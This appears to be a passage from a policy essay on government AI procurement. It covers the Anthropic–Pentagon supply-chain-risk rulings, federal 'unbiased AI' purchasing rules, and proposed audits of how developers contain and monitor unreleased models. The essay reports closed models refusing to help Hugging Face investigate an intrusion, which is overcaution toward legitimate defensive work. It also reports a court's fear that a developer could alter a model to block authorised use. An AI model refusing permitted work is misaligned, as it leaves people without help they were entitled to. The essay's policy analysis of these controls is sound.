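In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version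 before using it.

The government's behaviour hurt its case. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, while the ban was in dispute, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

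The appeals court in Washington took the risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law. The majority also rejected the free speech claim. As the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarises, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over contract terms, not its opinions.

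Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key places when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

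On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Supporters of the request include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

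In April, after the early rulings, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon. Defence contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work, but that separation may be hard to enforce. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Michael has said that Anthropic remains a designated risk "for the Defense Industrial Base", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

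### Who should set the limits

The government has a good argument for keeping control of military decisions, because elected leaders answer for them, unlike a private company. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. A commander can't sensibly plan operations that depend on a supplier that might not answer or might refuse. The Pentagon is also entitled to buy a product that does what it wants, and Lin agreed that it could choose any AI supplier.

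It is less clear why choosing another supplier wasn't enough. The Pentagon could have dropped the contract and bought from one of the "many other vendors" that Hegseth said had never raised such concerns. Instead it tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, including for work unrelated to defence. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

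When Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, he was doing roughly what a bolt maker does when it states a maximum load. A buyer that punishes such statements will hear fewer of them, which should worry anyone who wants customers to get honest information from developers. The comparison fits the surveillance prohibition less well, because a bolt maker doesn't usually refuse to sell to someone whose plans it dislikes. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because of its values, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a supplier should impose its values on a government.

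The dispute also shows how much a determined customer can and can't get. The agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. It gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept two despite the potential losses. Another developer might have given way. According to press reports in the court record, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, though Amodei dismissed that agreement's safety provisions as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

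### Federal rules on "unbiased AI"

Civilian agencies have their own purchasing rules, which concern a model's opinions more than its safety. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.
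- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be non-partisan, and its developer should not deliberately build ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal purchasing, issued a memorandum on how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, they should obtain four things from a vendor:

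1. its acceptable use policy
2. a model card, system card or data card
3. guidance for users
4. a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency that needs to know more can ask how the developer trained the model, what instructions and filters shape its answers, how it scored on tests for bias, and whether a reseller has modified it. The rules discourage agencies from demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data. New contracts must make compliance a condition, and a vendor that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

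The government argues that officials shouldn't rely on a model that distorts facts to suit its developer's politics. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Critics answer that there is no agreed test for neutrality, so an official could use the rule against a developer whose politics the administration dislikes. They also worry that a developer that adjusts a model to win federal contracts may sell the same model to the public. Developers can comply through disclosure, which makes the rule less intrusive than its title suggests.

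These rules may be most useful for safety as a precedent. A federal buyer has established that it can ask developers about training and testing and make the answers a condition of sale. Asking for an auditor's report on containment as well would take little extra work. So far, however, the required documents describe the model on sale. A system card may mention how the developer contains unreleased models, but the minimum list doesn't require this.

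### When the model refuses to help

Customers can have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. The July intrusion at Hugging Face followed a failure of one developer's containment. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help, Perrigo reports. The leading closed models generally refuse cybersecurity requests, partly because the White House worries about arming foreign adversaries.

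Nvidia used the incident to argue that defenders need advanced models that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. This argument has some merit, since an investigator who has to justify each question to get past a filter gives the attacker more time. But an attacker can download the same model and sometimes strip out its guardrails, and the developer can't recall it. Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models but wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed.

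Developers could also decide in advance which customers may have fewer restrictions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. This is like supplier qualification in reverse, with the developer approving its customers. It would work well for a large security firm but less well for a small company that discovers a break-in before it has been approved, so developers would also need a quick way to verify victims in an emergency.

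Refusals and containment are separate controls, and a customer can reasonably want fewer refusals and stronger containment. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer its questions, and it would also have been better off if OpenAI had kept its unreleased models in their sandbox. The Pentagon could likewise demand "any lawful use" and still require an audit of how its suppliers test and contain their models, because such an audit wouldn't restrict any military operation.

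### Safety audits in public contracts

A government has a better reason than a bank to ask for such an audit. If Americans would suffer 30% of the $10 billion of outside harm in the earlier example, the safeguard is worth $30 million a year to the United States, not counting the government's own losses as a customer. But the official who signs the contract has a budget and a task to finish, and may not consider harm to the public any more than a bank does. It would take a rule for all agencies to make officials count that harm.

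Most proposals have dealt with the product. In 2024 Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to include contract terms on safety and incident reporting. A Senate committee approved the bill, but Congress never passed it. In autumn 2024 the Biden administration also told agencies to negotiate terms on testing and incidents for riskier systems. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025 with a memorandum that puts more weight on competition and speed, though it keeps some requirements for high-impact uses. Schoemaker's third-party audits would also cover only the product. None of these measures would clearly have covered the experiment that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

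A better rule would require an outside audit of how the developer contains and monitors its models, including unreleased ones, and would let every agency rely on the same report. Six developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, so agencies could start by asking to read those auditors' reports. A developer that refused the audit would lose its federal sales. If those sales came to $100 million a year at a 50% profit margin, the developer would give up $50 million in profit to avoid a $10 million audit.

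The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to draft such a rule narrowly. The rule should apply the same published criteria to every developer and leave the decision to technical staff, with a right of appeal. It should not cover contract clauses on permitted uses. Otherwise an official could use containment as a pretext to fail a developer that refused to drop a use restriction. The government would also have to keep the rule in force when suppliers complain about the cost, which the Pentagon did not do with its cybersecurity assessments in July 2026.
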